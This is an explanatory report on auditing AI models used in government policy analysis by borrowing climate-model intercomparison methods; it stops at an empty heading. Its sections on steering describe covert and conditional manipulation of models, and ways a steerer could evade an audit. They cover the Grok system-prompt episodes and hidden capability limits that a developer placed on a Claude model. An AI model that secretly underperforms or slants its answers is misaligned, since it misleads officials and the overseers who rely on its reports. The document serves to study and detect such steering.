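# Auditing AI models used in policy analysis by structured intercomparison

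## Background: climate model intercomparison and AI in policy analysis

In a structured intercomparison, researchers run several models through the same specified experiment and compare the outputs. Climate scientists have done this since 1990 through two standing projects, the Atmospheric Model Intercomparison Project (AMIP) and the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP). The comparisons have exposed errors and hidden design choices that nobody could have found by studying one model alone. Governments now use AI models to sort evidence, draft rules and make forecasts. These models also differ from one another, often for innocent reasons, but someone could deliberately alter a model to make its advice favour a particular conclusion. An audit by intercomparison would put the same policy questions to a set of AI models, called a panel, and compare their answers for signs of deliberate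 alteration.

### Climate models, and why there are so many

A climate model is a computer program that simulates the atmosphere, oceans, land and ice. It divides the planet into a grid and calculates, step by step through time, how air, water and heat move between the cells. Grids have become much finer over the decades. *An evolving Coupled Model Intercomparison Project phase 7 (CMIP7) and Fast Track* (Dunne, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) puts the current resolution at around a quarter of a degree, or a little under 30 kilometres at the equator. Most clouds are smaller than that, so modellers have to approximate them, along with much else, and there is more than one defensible way to do so.

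Dozens of institutions build climate models. Each builds its model differently and so gets slightly different results (Dingley, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026, *How CMIP7 will shape the next wave of climate science*). Some early comparisons found larger differences. One project, begun in 1982, compared only the code that calculates how heat radiation passes through the air. Even for a clear sky, which should be the easy case, the codes disagreed by 30 to 70 watts per square metre (Durack, Taylor and colleagues, *The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP)*). Doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere changes the planet's energy balance by only about 4 watts per square metre.

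That comparison could not settle which code was right. Its organisers recommended checking the models against observations, and a follow-on project set out to collect the measurements.

Later in the 1980s, a project called FANGIO imposed the same change in sea surface temperature on 19 versions of atmospheric models to find out why models differed in how much warming they predicted when carbon dioxide rises. The main reason was that their clouds responded differently to warming, and that response in turn affected the warming. A modeller with a single model cannot tell how much the result depends on how the model treats clouds.

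### From AMIP to CMIP7

Weather forecasters began coordinated comparisons of their models in the early 1970s, but comparisons of climate models stayed sporadic for much longer. *The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project* (Touzé-Peiffer, Barberousse and Le Treut, 2020) describes a 1975 report by a US panel that compared results from models that had not run the same experiment, and a 1984 paper that compared the seasonal response of only two models. By the end of the 1980s, the World Climate Research Programme, the international body that coordinates the field, wanted a systematic comparison. The US Department of Energy provided computing facilities at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, and the Atmospheric Model Intercomparison Project (AMIP) started in 1990.

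AMIP is still the simplest example of how an intercomparison works. Every group simulated the same decade, 1979 to 1988, using the same observed sea surface temperatures and sea ice, and the same values for sunlight (1,365 watts per square metre) and carbon dioxide (345 parts per million). The groups returned their output in a standard format, and 26 "diagnostic subprojects" analysed different parts of it. Because the inputs were fixed, a difference between two models' rainfall had to come from the models themselves or from chance. Chance plays a part because even a single model gives somewhat different results when its starting conditions change slightly. The planners of a later phase encouraged groups to repeat their runs so that analysts could measure this variation. The same precaution applies to language models, which can give different answers when asked the same question twice.

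Touzé-Peiffer and colleagues count 31 modelling groups that had taken part in AMIP by 1995, which was almost the entire field. (Durack and colleagues count 27 model configurations in the first phase.) AMIP's official aims were to find out where the models differed from each other and from observations, and to work out why. The second aim is much harder, but an audit for manipulation needs it, because a difference with no known cause is not yet evidence of manipulation.

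AMIP prescribed the state of the ocean, so it could not simulate climate change. CMIP, whose first phase started in 1996, extended the method to coupled models, in which ocean and atmosphere act on each other. In its second phase, from 1997, all modelling groups had to run their models with carbon dioxide rising by 1% a year, an idealised input that was useful because it was simple and identical for everyone. An attempt around 2000 to collect far more detailed output required a lot of extra work from the groups, and they submitted only 12 complete sets.

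Only a few modelling groups could get at the data until the third phase, CMIP3, opened more than 30 terabytes of it to any student or researcher in the world. This let many more people check the models. But Touzé-Peiffer and colleagues think open data also widened the gap between the people who build models and the people who analyse them, and encouraged analysts to treat the models as black boxes. In their view, treating a model this way makes it very hard for an analysis to help anyone improve it. The sixth phase made the origins and consequences of systematic model biases one of its three guiding questions.

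CMIP's models already inform public decisions. Four of the seven figures in the summary for decision makers of the IPCC's fourth assessment were based on CMIP results. Dunne and colleagues list policy-relevant assessment as one of the project's roles, along with testing the models, scientific inquiry and exploring plausible futures. Researchers still dispute how much it proves when most of the models agree.

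The seventh phase is under way. Dingley and colleagues expect more than 30 modelling centres to contribute over five million gigabytes of data. Each centre runs a core set of simple, standard experiments that changes little between phases, and can add specialised ones from some 40 other comparison projects. Each must also describe its model in a standardised document, and a new open tool lets anyone quickly compare a model's output with observations. Results have begun to arrive. EERIE, a European ocean-modelling project, held a seminar on 16 November 2026, and the seminar notice, *All things CMIP7* (2026), lists temperature series and trends from data that centres had submitted or were about to submit. CLIVAR, an international programme on oceans and climate, is supporting a three-day workshop in January 2027 to analyse the new runs before an IPCC deadline on 15 March.

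### How governments use AI in policy analysis

AI models used in policy analysis are of two rather different kinds. One kind forecasts a quantity, either physical (rainfall, flood levels) or economic (inflation, tax receipts). Gavin (2026) reports in *AI and climate modeling update*, a post on the climate scientists' blog RealClimate, that two AI weather models, AIFS from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts and Google's WeatherNext 3, sometimes beat physics-based models on short-term measures. These systems learn correlations from past weather, not physics. There is already an intercomparison of AI climate models, AIMIP.

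The other kind is the language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text in reply to instructions. Officials use language models to summarise evidence, appraise options or draft rules. A summary of fifty thousand letters from the public is much harder to check than a rainfall forecast, which anyone can check the next day, because checking the summary means reading the letters that the model was used to avoid reading.

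The UK government's tool Consult sorts responses to public consultations into themes. In 2025 it processed more than 50,000 responses to the Independent Water Commission, a review that preceded the decision to abolish Ofwat, the water regulator. According to the government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, the job took about two hours and cost £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking the results. Consult agreed with one or both of two groups of human reviewers almost 83% of the time, while the two groups agreed with each other 55% of the time.

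The 83% figure slightly overstates Consult's performance, because Consult had two chances to match and each human group had one. The F1 score, a common measure of agreement between two sets of labels, is a fairer comparison. Consult scored 0.79 and 0.82 against the two groups, and the groups scored 0.74 against each other, so Consult still did better. But neither measure tests for steering, because a tool can match people on most responses and misclassify the rest in the same direction without an average score showing it.

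DSIT's *Consult*, an earlier official record published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology in May 2025, explains in more detail how the tool works. At that stage Consult ran OpenAI's GPT-4o through a chain of instructions. The model first judged whether each response agreed with the proposal. It then generated topics, merged duplicates, reworded the topics neutrally, and assigned responses to them. The risks the department lists include that proprietary models may carry biases from their training data, and that their opacity makes it difficult to explain their results. The department relies on human review to address these risks. Analysts can relabel the themes, and the tool makes no decisions. This is sensible, but an analyst who sees only the finished themes may not notice that one is missing.

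By July 2026 demand for the tool exceeded capacity, and the UK government's *Consult* (2026) offered departments a waitlist ahead of a full rollout across government in 2027. MHCLG Digital's *Stress-testing an AI tool to explore its potential for faster local plans* (2026) describes how the housing ministry has been testing AI on responses to local planning consultations. Another government tool, Redbox, summarised long documents and drafted briefing notes for 5,330 officials at its peak. The government has since stopped developing it because commercial products such as Microsoft Copilot now do similar work.

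The US federal inventory for 2025 lists 3,611 AI uses across 56 agencies, up 105% in a year, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). The inventory covers AI of every kind, and the total alone doesn't show how many of those uses involve policy.

The evidence on AI in rule drafting comes from journalists. In January 2026 ProPublica reported, based on Department of Transportation records and interviews with six staff members, that the department planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini. Staff recalled a presenter telling them that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work. The department's general counsel wanted to get from an idea to a complete draft in 30 days, and one staff member said the department had already used AI to draft an unpublished aviation rule. Critics quoted in the story worried mainly about mistakes. *AI's growing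 role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026) adds the concern that agencies will find decisions made with AI harder to explain and defend. *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write* (Stan, 2026) reports that congressional staff are writing legislation with Claude and ChatGPT, and that congressional lawyers say fixing these drafts takes longer than drafting from scratch would.

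Public registers may omit some AI tools. The US housing department has considered an AI tool for judging whether regulations comply with a Supreme Court ruling on the powers of agencies, and FedScoop notes that the department's AI inventory does not list it. The tool may be missing only because nobody has used it, but an auditor who relied on the inventory would not know to ask about it.

### Bias, tuning and steering

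A model's advice can favour one option for several reasons, and these call for different responses. For example, a transport ministry might ask a language model to compare a new railway with a wider motorway and get an appraisal that favours the motorway.

**Structural bias** is error that comes from how a model is built, rather than from chance or one adjustable setting. For example, a model might overstate the cost of rail because it learned from studies that gave most of their attention to railways that ran over budget. Nobody chose this bias, and the developer may not know about it.

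**Tuning** means adjusting a model's settings or training so that its outputs meet chosen targets. For example, if the ministry's analysts find that the appraisals leave out maintenance costs, they might rewrite the instructions until the outputs match appraisals by their own economists. Serious users commonly do something like this. DSIT records that the Consult team did not train GPT-4o further but repeatedly revised and tested its instructions.

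**Steering** is any change that moves a model's answers towards a conclusion or interest someone has chosen. For example, the minister might have staff instruct the model to prioritise commuters' journey times, and publish those instructions in the appraisal. This is not improper, because governments are entitled to priorities and a reader who dislikes this one can give the result less weight.

Steering becomes **hidden steering** when the people who rely on the model don't know about it. For example, the company that supplies the model might also build roads, and might have trained the model to favour motorways without telling the ministry. The company would then be the principal, meaning the person, firm or state whose interest the steered model serves.

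**Conditional steering** changes a model's answers only on certain inputs. The road builder could train the model to favour a motorway only when the company's own bid is among the options. Every other appraisal would be as good as before, probably including those the ministry used to test the model before buying it.

These categories can be hard to tell apart in practice. Tuning and steering can use exactly the same techniques, but the analysts adjusted the model to reproduce careful work, whatever it concluded, while the road builder adjusted it to reach a chosen conclusion. A single output doesn't show this difference in purpose or whether a slant was deliberate. An appraisal that overstates rail costs because of unbalanced training data may be identical to one from a model that someone deliberately adjusted to overstate them. Comparing models can reveal a slant, but finding its cause takes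 other evidence, about how the developer trained the model or who gains from its answers.

### Where the analogy with climate models breaks down

According to Durack and colleagues, climate modelling groups that join an intercomparison must make their output available for outside scrutiny and follow a defined experimental design. Neither practice was normal before these projects. CMIP7 also requires groups to document their models. A group whose model produces too much tropical rain would generally like to know about it, and the model cannot produce less rain in response to being evaluated in AMIP.

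Someone who has secretly steered a model wants to keep the steering hidden. They can decline to take part in the audit, hand over a copy without the steering, mislead the auditor about the training, or confine the steering to inputs the auditor is unlikely to try. Climate intercomparison has had little need for defences against these tactics, so auditors can borrow few from it.

Climate modellers could compare output from the Atmospheric Model Intercomparison Project (AMIP) with observations of the atmosphere from 1979 to 1988. An auditor can test an AI model that forecasts rainfall in the same way, but no comparable record shows whether a ministry should have built a railway.

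Auditors can get access to language models more easily than to climate models. A climate model is a huge program that usually only its own centre is set up to run, so AMIP depended on volunteers. Anyone with an account can question a commercial language model, even if its developer doesn't want to be in the panel. However, officials often use something other than the public version. Consult, for example, adds its own chain of instructions to a model and runs it on the government's private service. The Consult team has published its code, which helps auditors, but other departments and suppliers may not publish theirs.

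As of December 2026 nobody appears to have proposed or run a CMIP-style audit of language models for policy use, although a small or unpublished effort would be easy to miss. Some parts of such an audit exist. *Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) proposes audits of the company that develops a model, the model before its release, and the applications that others build on it. Distinguishing the model from its applications is useful for a case like Consult, where a lean could come from GPT-4o or from the instructions around it. But none of these audits consists of running rival models through the same experiment. The published tests of Consult compared it with people, not with other models.

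In *Large language models in climate and sustainability policy*, Larosa, Hoyas and colleagues (2025) come closer to the form of a structured intercomparison. They took paragraphs from the climate pledges that countries submit to the United Nations and had two models, GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0, match the text to the UN's development goals. They tried three instructions that differed in a single idea, asking for the top three goals by "dominance", "relevance" or "prominence", and ran each one three times. Both models were therefore given the same experiment, with controlled variations and repeated runs. But the purpose was to choose a tool and a wording, not to look for manipulation, and when only two models are compared, a disagreement doesn't show which one is the outlier.

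Applying the experience of climate model intercomparison to AI audits requires extrapolation. More than three decades of climate comparisons give good reason to think that a common experiment will expose differences between models, but much less reason to think it will expose a difference that someone is trying to hide.

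## Deciding what to look for and which models to compare

An auditor has to start with a suspicion about who might want to steer the model and what they could change, and then choose models for comparison accordingly. A slant in a model's advice might come from its original training or from a sentence that a supplier later added to its instructions, and these call for different comparisons. If a ministry distrusts the company that trained its model, it needs models from other companies. If it trusts that company but has doubts about the contractor that built the application, it will learn more from the same model without the contractor's software.

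### Where steering can enter

Several parties usually shape a language model before an official uses it. The developer first trains a base model on a huge collection of text, so that it can continue any passage plausibly. In post-training, the developer trains it further on sample answers and ratings so that it follows instructions and answers in a particular way. Whoever deploys the model writes a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the model receives before every question and that users often cannot see. Many systems also search the web or a database and give the model the documents they retrieve along with the question. The vendor's application connects these parts and can reword the question, choose which model receives it or filter the answer.

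Someone could steer the answers at any of these points. Each point has a comparison that suits it, and each comparison has a weakness.

| Where steering enters | What to compare the suspect model with | What else could explain a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Other developers' models, or an earlier version that predates the suspect data | Anything else that differs between the developers or the versions |
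| Post-training | The base model before post-training | Ordinary post-training, which changes answers a great deal on purpose |
| System prompt | The same model with a blank or different system prompt | Chance variation, or the loss of harmless instructions |
| Retrieved documents | The same model with search switched off, or with documents that the auditor supplies | Missing information |
| Vendor's application | The same model reached directly through its developer's own service | Different settings or model versions on the two routes |

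As in AMIP, holding more things fixed leaves fewer possible causes of any difference, which is a reason to compare a model with its closest relatives. But close relatives may also share the steering. If a developer began favouring a client two years ago, last year's version of the model will favour the client too, and comparing it with this year's won't reveal the steering. Models from other developers are less likely to share the steering, but they differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell what causes a gap between them. It therefore makes sense to use other developers' models first to find a gap, and then close relatives to locate its source.

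Some of these comparisons are hard to make. Developers of closed models rarely give outsiders access to the base model. Even with access, an auditor has to adapt the questions, because a base model has not been trained to answer them. The auditor might, for example, give it a half-finished briefing note to complete. Developers also retire earlier versions, so an auditor who may want to compare them later should collect their answers before then. If someone plants slanted text on the public web, every developer who collects web text may pick it up, and a panel of current models would then all lean the same way.

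Retrieval can tilt an answer unintentionally. According to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, when users asked its model Grok 4 what it thought about a topic, the model searched for what xAI or Musk had said, in order to match the company's position (quoted in Willison, 2025). xAI treated this as a fault and changed the prompts. If nobody chose this outcome, it was not steering, but users who asked for an opinion still got answers tilted towards the owner's. Comparing the model's answers with search on and off would have shown how much those statements mattered, because the model could not have looked them up without search.

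### Steering through changed instructions

The best-documented cases of steering through a system prompt also involve Grok, which answers users' questions on Musk's social network X. On 14 May 2025, someone at xAI changed the bot's prompt. The change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", according to a company statement reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*. Grok then began answering questions on unrelated topics, such as baseball and video games, with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. Musk had promoted this claim, which courts, journalists and human rights groups have widely disputed.

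Users noticed the change because the answers were so obviously out of place. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, sent Grok a photograph from a dog show and asked "is this true?" Grok replied about attacks on white farmers. In a story carried by Newsday (2025), she said that someone had clearly hard-coded the response, because chatbot answers normally vary and these kept making nearly identical points. She also thought that whoever did it had made a mistake that caused the response to appear far more often than intended. If she is right, a more careful version, confined to questions about South Africa, would not have produced the strange replies to questions about baseball that users noticed.

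xAI said the change had bypassed its review process. It promised to publish its system prompts and to set up a monitoring team that would work around the clock. It did not name the person responsible or give the exact wording, so the public account of the cause depends on the company's word. That account is plausible, though. The behaviour started suddenly and stopped within about a day, which fits a changed prompt better than retraining.

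Three months earlier, several users had read Grok's system prompt, which xAI let them see, and found a different instruction: "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". According to Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, xAI's cofounder Igor Babuschkin said that an employee had added the line without asking anyone, that Musk was not involved, and that xAI had removed it as soon as people pointed it out. He took the episode as a sign that open prompts work.

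They did work in that case, but the prompt may not have been the only influence on the answers. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that Grok's answers to the same questions stayed softer after xAI removed the line. In tests that April, Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspects fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) or some other control. Babuschkin replied "Good point" when someone asked xAI to be open about such controls too. An ordinary model update could have had the same effect. To find out whether the model itself had changed, an auditor would have needed to run a copy from before the episode with the same prompt and search results.

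A published prompt can also differ from the one in use. On 7 July 2025 xAI updated code that fed into the Grok bot, which then began receiving old instructions that the company had abandoned. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that the update was live for 16 hours. In that time Grok praised Hitler, and xAI later said that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model", according to iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). One of the instructions that xAI blamed told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Willison found that this text was nowhere in the history of xAI's published prompts, which the company was updating by hand. An auditor who tested the underlying model with the published prompt would have missed the problem, so the panel has to include the product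 that officials use.

A more recent case is closer to conditional steering. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it limited the model's performance on requests related to building highly capable AI, such as designing systems for training large models. *Behold Mythos!*, a DeepLearning.AI news article, lists the methods as modified prompts, small amounts of fine-tuning, and steering vectors, which alter a model's internal activity as it runs. Anthropic described the limit in the system card, the technical document that accompanies a release, but users got no notice when it applied. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the company backed down after researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage". In November, Anthropic denied new claims that it had trained Claude to sabotage users' work, but admitted that it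 had hidden the June limits, according to *Anthropic denies Claude secretly sabotages developers' AI projects* (MadRobot, 2026).

The June limit made some answers worse without steering them toward any policy conclusion. But a company could use the same methods to favour a client, and a panel that answered only ordinary policy questions would never have triggered the limit.

After the reversal, Anthropic began telling users when the limit applied. *Anthropic Reverses Course on Hidden AI Restrictions Following Developer Backlash* explains that programs sending a flagged request now get a reason for the refusal, while ordinary users see their question go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Such switching affects what an auditor measures. On one test of AI agents, Claude Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, according to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*. The pass rate was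 17.6% on tasks that the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. The combined score of 22.0% is accurate for the product but not for either model.

A product's name may not identify the model behind it. In October 2026, Musk said that Grok Bot would use Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (Constantin 2026, *Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, says Musk*). An auditor who put both Grok Bot and Claude Opus 5.5 in a panel might sometimes be comparing a model with itself. The auditor should therefore record the date, the access route and, where the vendor discloses it, the model that answered each question.

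People made all of these discoveries without a structured comparison, by noticing absurd answers or by reading an instruction or the developer's own documentation. This is some evidence that simple checks work and should come first. It also means that the known cases are the clumsy or disclosed ones, and nobody knows how many carefully concealed ones exist.

### Ensembles of opportunity

An auditor looking for steering by a developer needs models from other developers, and the obvious choices are those on the market. Climate scientists call collections assembled this way "ensembles of opportunity" and have long argued about them.

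Tebaldi and Knutti (2007), in *The use of the multi-model ensemble in probabilistic climate projections*, call the sample of models in such ensembles "neither systematic nor random". Organisers ask for results from anyone willing to contribute, and whether a group takes part depends on its interest, funding and computing power. AMIP was open to every atmospheric model. Touzé-Peiffer and colleagues note that in CMIP6 even the scenario runs, which are central to the IPCC's reports, were voluntary. A later collection could have a different mix of models and give a different result, even if nobody had learned anything new about the climate.

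Their second complaint is that nobody designed the models to cover the range of plausible answers. Each group adjusts its model to match observations as closely as possible, then rarely checks whether other settings would fit the past equally well but predict a different future. In lecture slides from the same year, Knutti (2007) called the resulting set of models a "collection of best guesses".

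Tebaldi and Knutti's main example was climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. The full-scale models in the collection gave values from about 2.0 to 4.5°C. Studies that combined observations with simpler models, or with many variants of one model, mostly found a substantial probability of values above 4.5°C, perhaps as high as 6°C or more. Tebaldi and Knutti concluded that the spread among the models in the collection was probably a minimum estimate of the uncertainty.

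Stainforth, Allen and colleagues (2007), in *Confidence, uncertainty and decision-support relevance in climate predictions*, reached a similar view from a different kind of ensemble. They examined 408 versions of a single climate model, each with different settings, under doubled carbon dioxide. Winter rainfall around the Mediterranean fell by as much as 28% in some versions and rose by as much as 20% in others. They called this range "a lower bound on the maximum range of uncertainty" because they expected further experiments to widen it.

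Defenders of these ensembles accept much of this. Knutti adds in his own slides that the collection is "pretty much all we have". The IPCC (2007) argued that the average of several models should be more accurate than the individual models to the extent that the models' errors are independent, and cited seasonal forecasts and simulations of the present climate in which it was.

Even a haphazard collection of models can be useful in an audit, because it can expose an outlier. *Developing Guidelines for Working with Multi-Model Ensembles in CMIP*, by Katzenberger, Perez-Carrasquilla and colleagues, describes a case from El Niño forecasting in which comparing several models revealed unusual behaviour. Researchers traced it to a previously unknown fault in a dataset that reconstructs past weather. Stainforth and colleagues also think that the models' dependence on one another makes their agreement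 less reassuring but their disagreements more useful for understanding each model.

An auditor of AI models doesn't have to wait for volunteers, but a panel of whatever is on sale is still an ensemble of opportunity. Developers build models they expect customers to pay for, and none of them is trying to cover the range of defensible policy advice. If the panel's spread is only a lower bound on that range, an answer outside the spread may still be defensible. For example, if eight models recommend a motorway because they all learned from the same transport studies, and a ninth recommends a railway because its developer added better evidence on rail, the ninth may be the only one that is right.

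A comparison can also miss a slant that every model on the panel shares. If a law required every developer in one country to take a certain position on a subject, a panel drawn only from that country would show no outlier. Changes to the panel can alter the verdict on a model that has stayed the same. An answer that looked ordinary in March might look extreme in June because two vendors had withdrawn their products.

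### Choosing a better panel

The easiest remedy is to choose carefully among existing models. Katzenberger and colleagues count more than 84 climate models from at least 43 institutes, and give good performance and less duplicated information as the two main aims in choosing a subset. Both aims suit an AI audit. A weak model gives erratic answers, which widen the spread and make a steered model harder to spot, and models that share an ancestor add less information than the same number of unrelated models. An AI audit also needs models whose developers have no tie to the suspected principal. If a road builder might have paid for favourable advice, the auditor should leave out other models the builder has invested in, or at least analyse them separately.

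An auditor who deliberately selects the models could abuse that discretion by looking at the answers first and then dropping any model that contradicts the conclusion they want. Writing down the selection rules before asking any questions largely prevents this, but the rules can still be poor. Katzenberger and colleagues note that the IPCC's fourth assessment included projections only from models with predecessors in earlier generations. An AI auditor who similarly included only models from established developers would exclude those from newcomers, which might differ most from the rest.

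With an open-weight model, whose trained weights anyone can download, the auditor can keep an exact copy, write the system prompt and control what the model retrieves. No vendor can change the model halfway through the audit or send difficult questions to another one. Some developers also publish the base model, which lets the auditor examine the effects of post-training. An open-weight model isn't necessarily neutral, because its developer can steer it in training before publishing the weights. If the ministry's own model is closed, open models can serve only as the comparison.

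The auditor could also train models for the purpose, for example by taking an open-weight base model and giving it several different kinds of post-training. These variants would show how far ordinary choices in post-training can move an answer, which is useful when a developer blames such choices for a slant. The auditor would also know that nobody had asked for a particular conclusion at that stage. (An auditor could instead steer one variant on purpose, to check that the audit catches it.)

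Climate modellers have tried something similar by running one model many times with different settings, as in the 408 versions above. Tebaldi and Knutti find this very valuable but think it covers only part of the uncertainty, because it is hard to capture choices about basic design by varying one model's settings, however widely. Stainforth and colleagues add that the results tend to cluster around the original model's behaviour. A hundred variants of one language model would have the same weakness. They would all share any slant in its training data, and their close agreement would be mostly evidence about the base model. Training a new base model on different data would help more, but few auditors could afford it.

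For most audits, a deliberately chosen mix of commercial and open-weight models is the best starting point. Training its own models is worth the expense for an auditor when the dispute is about a specific training choice.

### An example: nine models and two firms

The following invented case illustrates the later steps. A ministry is deciding how much public support to give two battery manufacturers, Firm A and Firm B. It drafts its appraisals with an AI assistant that a supplier has built on another company's language model. Officials learn that the supplier's parent company owns a stake in Firm A. They suspect that the assistant favours Firm A, although nothing in its appraisals is plainly wrong.

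The ministry compares nine language models. One is its own assistant, which it tests exactly as officials use it. The remaining eight come from other developers, none with a known financial tie to either firm. Five are commercial and three are open-weight models that the ministry runs itself.

Each model answers 400 pairs of questions about support for the two firms. One question might be whether the government should guarantee a £50 million loan to Firm A for a factory that would employ 600 people. The other question in the pair replaces Firm A with Firm B and changes nothing else. Each answer gets a score from 0, for strong opposition to the support, to 100, for an unreserved recommendation. If a model scores 70 on the Firm A version and 62 on the Firm B version, the gap on that pair is 8 points in Firm A's favour. The nine models produce 7,200 answers in total, before any repeats.

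Pairing the questions removes part of the ensemble-of-opportunity problem. A model that gives low scores to all industrial subsidies will have a gap near zero between the two versions, so the panel doesn't need to represent every reasonable view of subsidies. It still has to reflect the innocent causes of a preference for one firm. For example, Firm A may be older and better known, with more favourable press coverage in every model's training data. If the other eight models also favour Firm A by a few points, a similar gap in the ministry's assistant is weak evidence against the supplier.

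The ministry also arranges access to the assistant's underlying language model directly from its developer, without the supplier's prompt, documents or software. It leaves this model out of the panel of nine, because including it would count nearly the same model twice, and saves it for a follow-up test. If the assistant favours Firm A much more than the other eight models do, and the underlying model does not, the cause is probably something the supplier added. If the underlying model favours Firm A just as much, the ministry should focus on the developer.

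## Setting a common experiment

Once the ministry has its nine models, it has to decide what to ask them and under what conditions. The closest precedent is the AI Model Intercomparison Project (AIMIP), which applies AMIP's design to AI models of the atmosphere. AIMIP's organisers had to work out how to compare models that learn from data, a problem AMIP's organisers never faced. Nobody in AIMIP was looking for manipulation, however.

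### AIMIP's rules

*AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) sets out the rules and the first results. The eight models came from six groups: Ai2 (the Allen Institute for AI), Google Research, NVIDIA, the University of Maryland, the University of Washington working with NVIDIA, and ArchesWeather. Google's two models attach machine learning to a conventional physics core, while NVIDIA's uses sea temperatures to generate each snapshot of the weather independently. The other five learn from data how the atmosphere changes from one time step to the next.

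Every model had to simulate the atmosphere from late 1978 to the end of 2024, using the same observed sea surface temperatures and sea ice. AIMIP took this design from AMIP. An AI model's behaviour also depends on its training data, so AIMIP fixed that too. Groups could train only on the years 1979 to 2014 of ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather from observations and a forecasting model. This left 2015 to 2024 for testing the models on years outside their training data.

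The University of Washington's entry didn't quite comply, because it was an existing version of the DLESyM model whose training data ran to June 2016 and so included a year and a half of the test period. Henn and colleagues kept it in, reported the exception and noted that it might have gained some advantage. This seems the right way to treat an imperfect entrant when excluding it would shrink the panel.

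Each group ran its model five times, for example from slightly different starting conditions, to show how much the results vary by chance. The groups also had to return a set list of variables under CMIP's standard names and units, so that analysts could reuse tools built for conventional models. PCMDI's *AIMIP (PROTOTYPE)*, a web page from the US centre that has long evaluated CMIP models, already uses such tools. Even so, some groups supplied air pressure at the surface and others at sea level, and the ArchesWeather models produced no rainfall data.

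The rules also called for open weights and detailed documentation of training, including how each group chose its settings and its final version. In the public review of *AIMIP Phase 1* (2026), the journal's executive editor objected that the paper's links led to sites such as GitHub, which the journal does not accept as permanent archives, and that nothing appeared to stop authors from removing their data. The team moved everything to permanent archives within about a month. An auditor of commercial AI has even more reason to insist on permanent archives, because the stored answers may be the only record of a model that its vendor has retired.

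AIMIP also asked for simulations in which the whole sea surface was 2 or 4°C warmer than observed. Nothing like this appears in the training data, so a model can't pass the test by reproducing memorized data.

Models could not use carbon dioxide as an input, which is an odd rule for a climate project. Carbon dioxide concentration has climbed steadily, so a model that receives it can infer the date. The model can then memorise when each major El Niño (a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific) occurred, instead of learning how the atmosphere responds to a warm Pacific. It would do very well on the training years but might be useless in a different climate.

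### What AIMIP found

*Introducing AIMIP* (Henn, 2026) reports that most of the AI models had smaller average errors against ERA5 than the conventional climate model GFDL-CM4 did, and that the best roughly halved the error in fields such as near-surface temperature. But the comparison favoured the AI models, because they were trained on ERA5, while GFDL-CM4 was not tuned to match it. GFDL-CM4 was also the only conventional model included, and its single run ended in 2014, so AIMIP can't show how a conventional model would have done in the held-back decade.

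The models differed much more in how they handled change.

| AI models | Warming in 2015–2024 | Air temperature when the sea is 2 or 4°C warmer |
|---|---|---|
| NeuralGCM, DLESyM | Fairly close to ERA5 | Rises about as much as the sea, and more over land, as in the conventional model |
| ArchesWeather, ArchesWeatherGen | Fairly close to ERA5 | Rises, but without the extra warming over land |
| ACE2.1-ERA5, cBottle-1.3, MD-1.5 | Too little | Rises too little over the ocean and falls over land |

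Nobody knows the exact answer for the warmer seas, and Henn and colleagues judge the results against what physics-based models predict. Still, a result in which land cools as the ocean warms is implausible.

NVIDIA's cBottle-1.3 shows that a good score can mislead. Its map of warming between 1979 and 2014 was among the more accurate, with errors about the size of the conventional model's, but it simulated cooling over land when the sea warmed. *Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response* (2026) describes a similar result for an AI ocean model tested on the climate of 6,000 years ago. As training went on, better scores on the usual measures did not guarantee better performance in that climate. An auditor should expect the same of language models. Nine models could give nearly identical advice on ordinary questions and disagree on an unusual one.

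Some of the divergence may come from a gap in the instructions, which didn't say what to enter for sea temperature over land, where it has no value. NVIDIA used a constant 290 kelvin (about 17°C), even when the sea warmed. The DLESyM group used values from the nearby sea, which rose as it warmed. Henn and colleagues don't think this explains everything, since Ai2's model needed no filling and still cooled the land. But groups can follow the same instruction and run different experiments, and an instruction such as "turn off web search" could easily mean different things in two vendors' products.

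Ai2's model also shows what the ban on carbon dioxide as an input achieved. An earlier version, which received carbon dioxide, had reproduced the historical warming. The AIMIP version did not, although the warming sea should have been enough to produce it. Yermakov, Arcomano and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Variable Masking for Climate Emulation in ACE* that the Ai2 models given carbon dioxide had apparently relied more on its steady rise than on the sea. One of these models failed to warm at the expected rate when researchers held carbon dioxide at its 1979 level. Nobody could have told from the earlier version's score that it reproduced the warming at least partly for the wrong reason.

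A model can sometimes infer a removed input from the inputs that remain. One referee called sea temperature a "back-door" for the carbon dioxide signal because the two have risen together, and Henn and colleagues accept that models can exploit the correlation. Similarly, an auditor who deletes a firm's name from a question may not hide the firm's identity if the question still mentions the town where the firm plans to build.

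### Versions, settings and wordings

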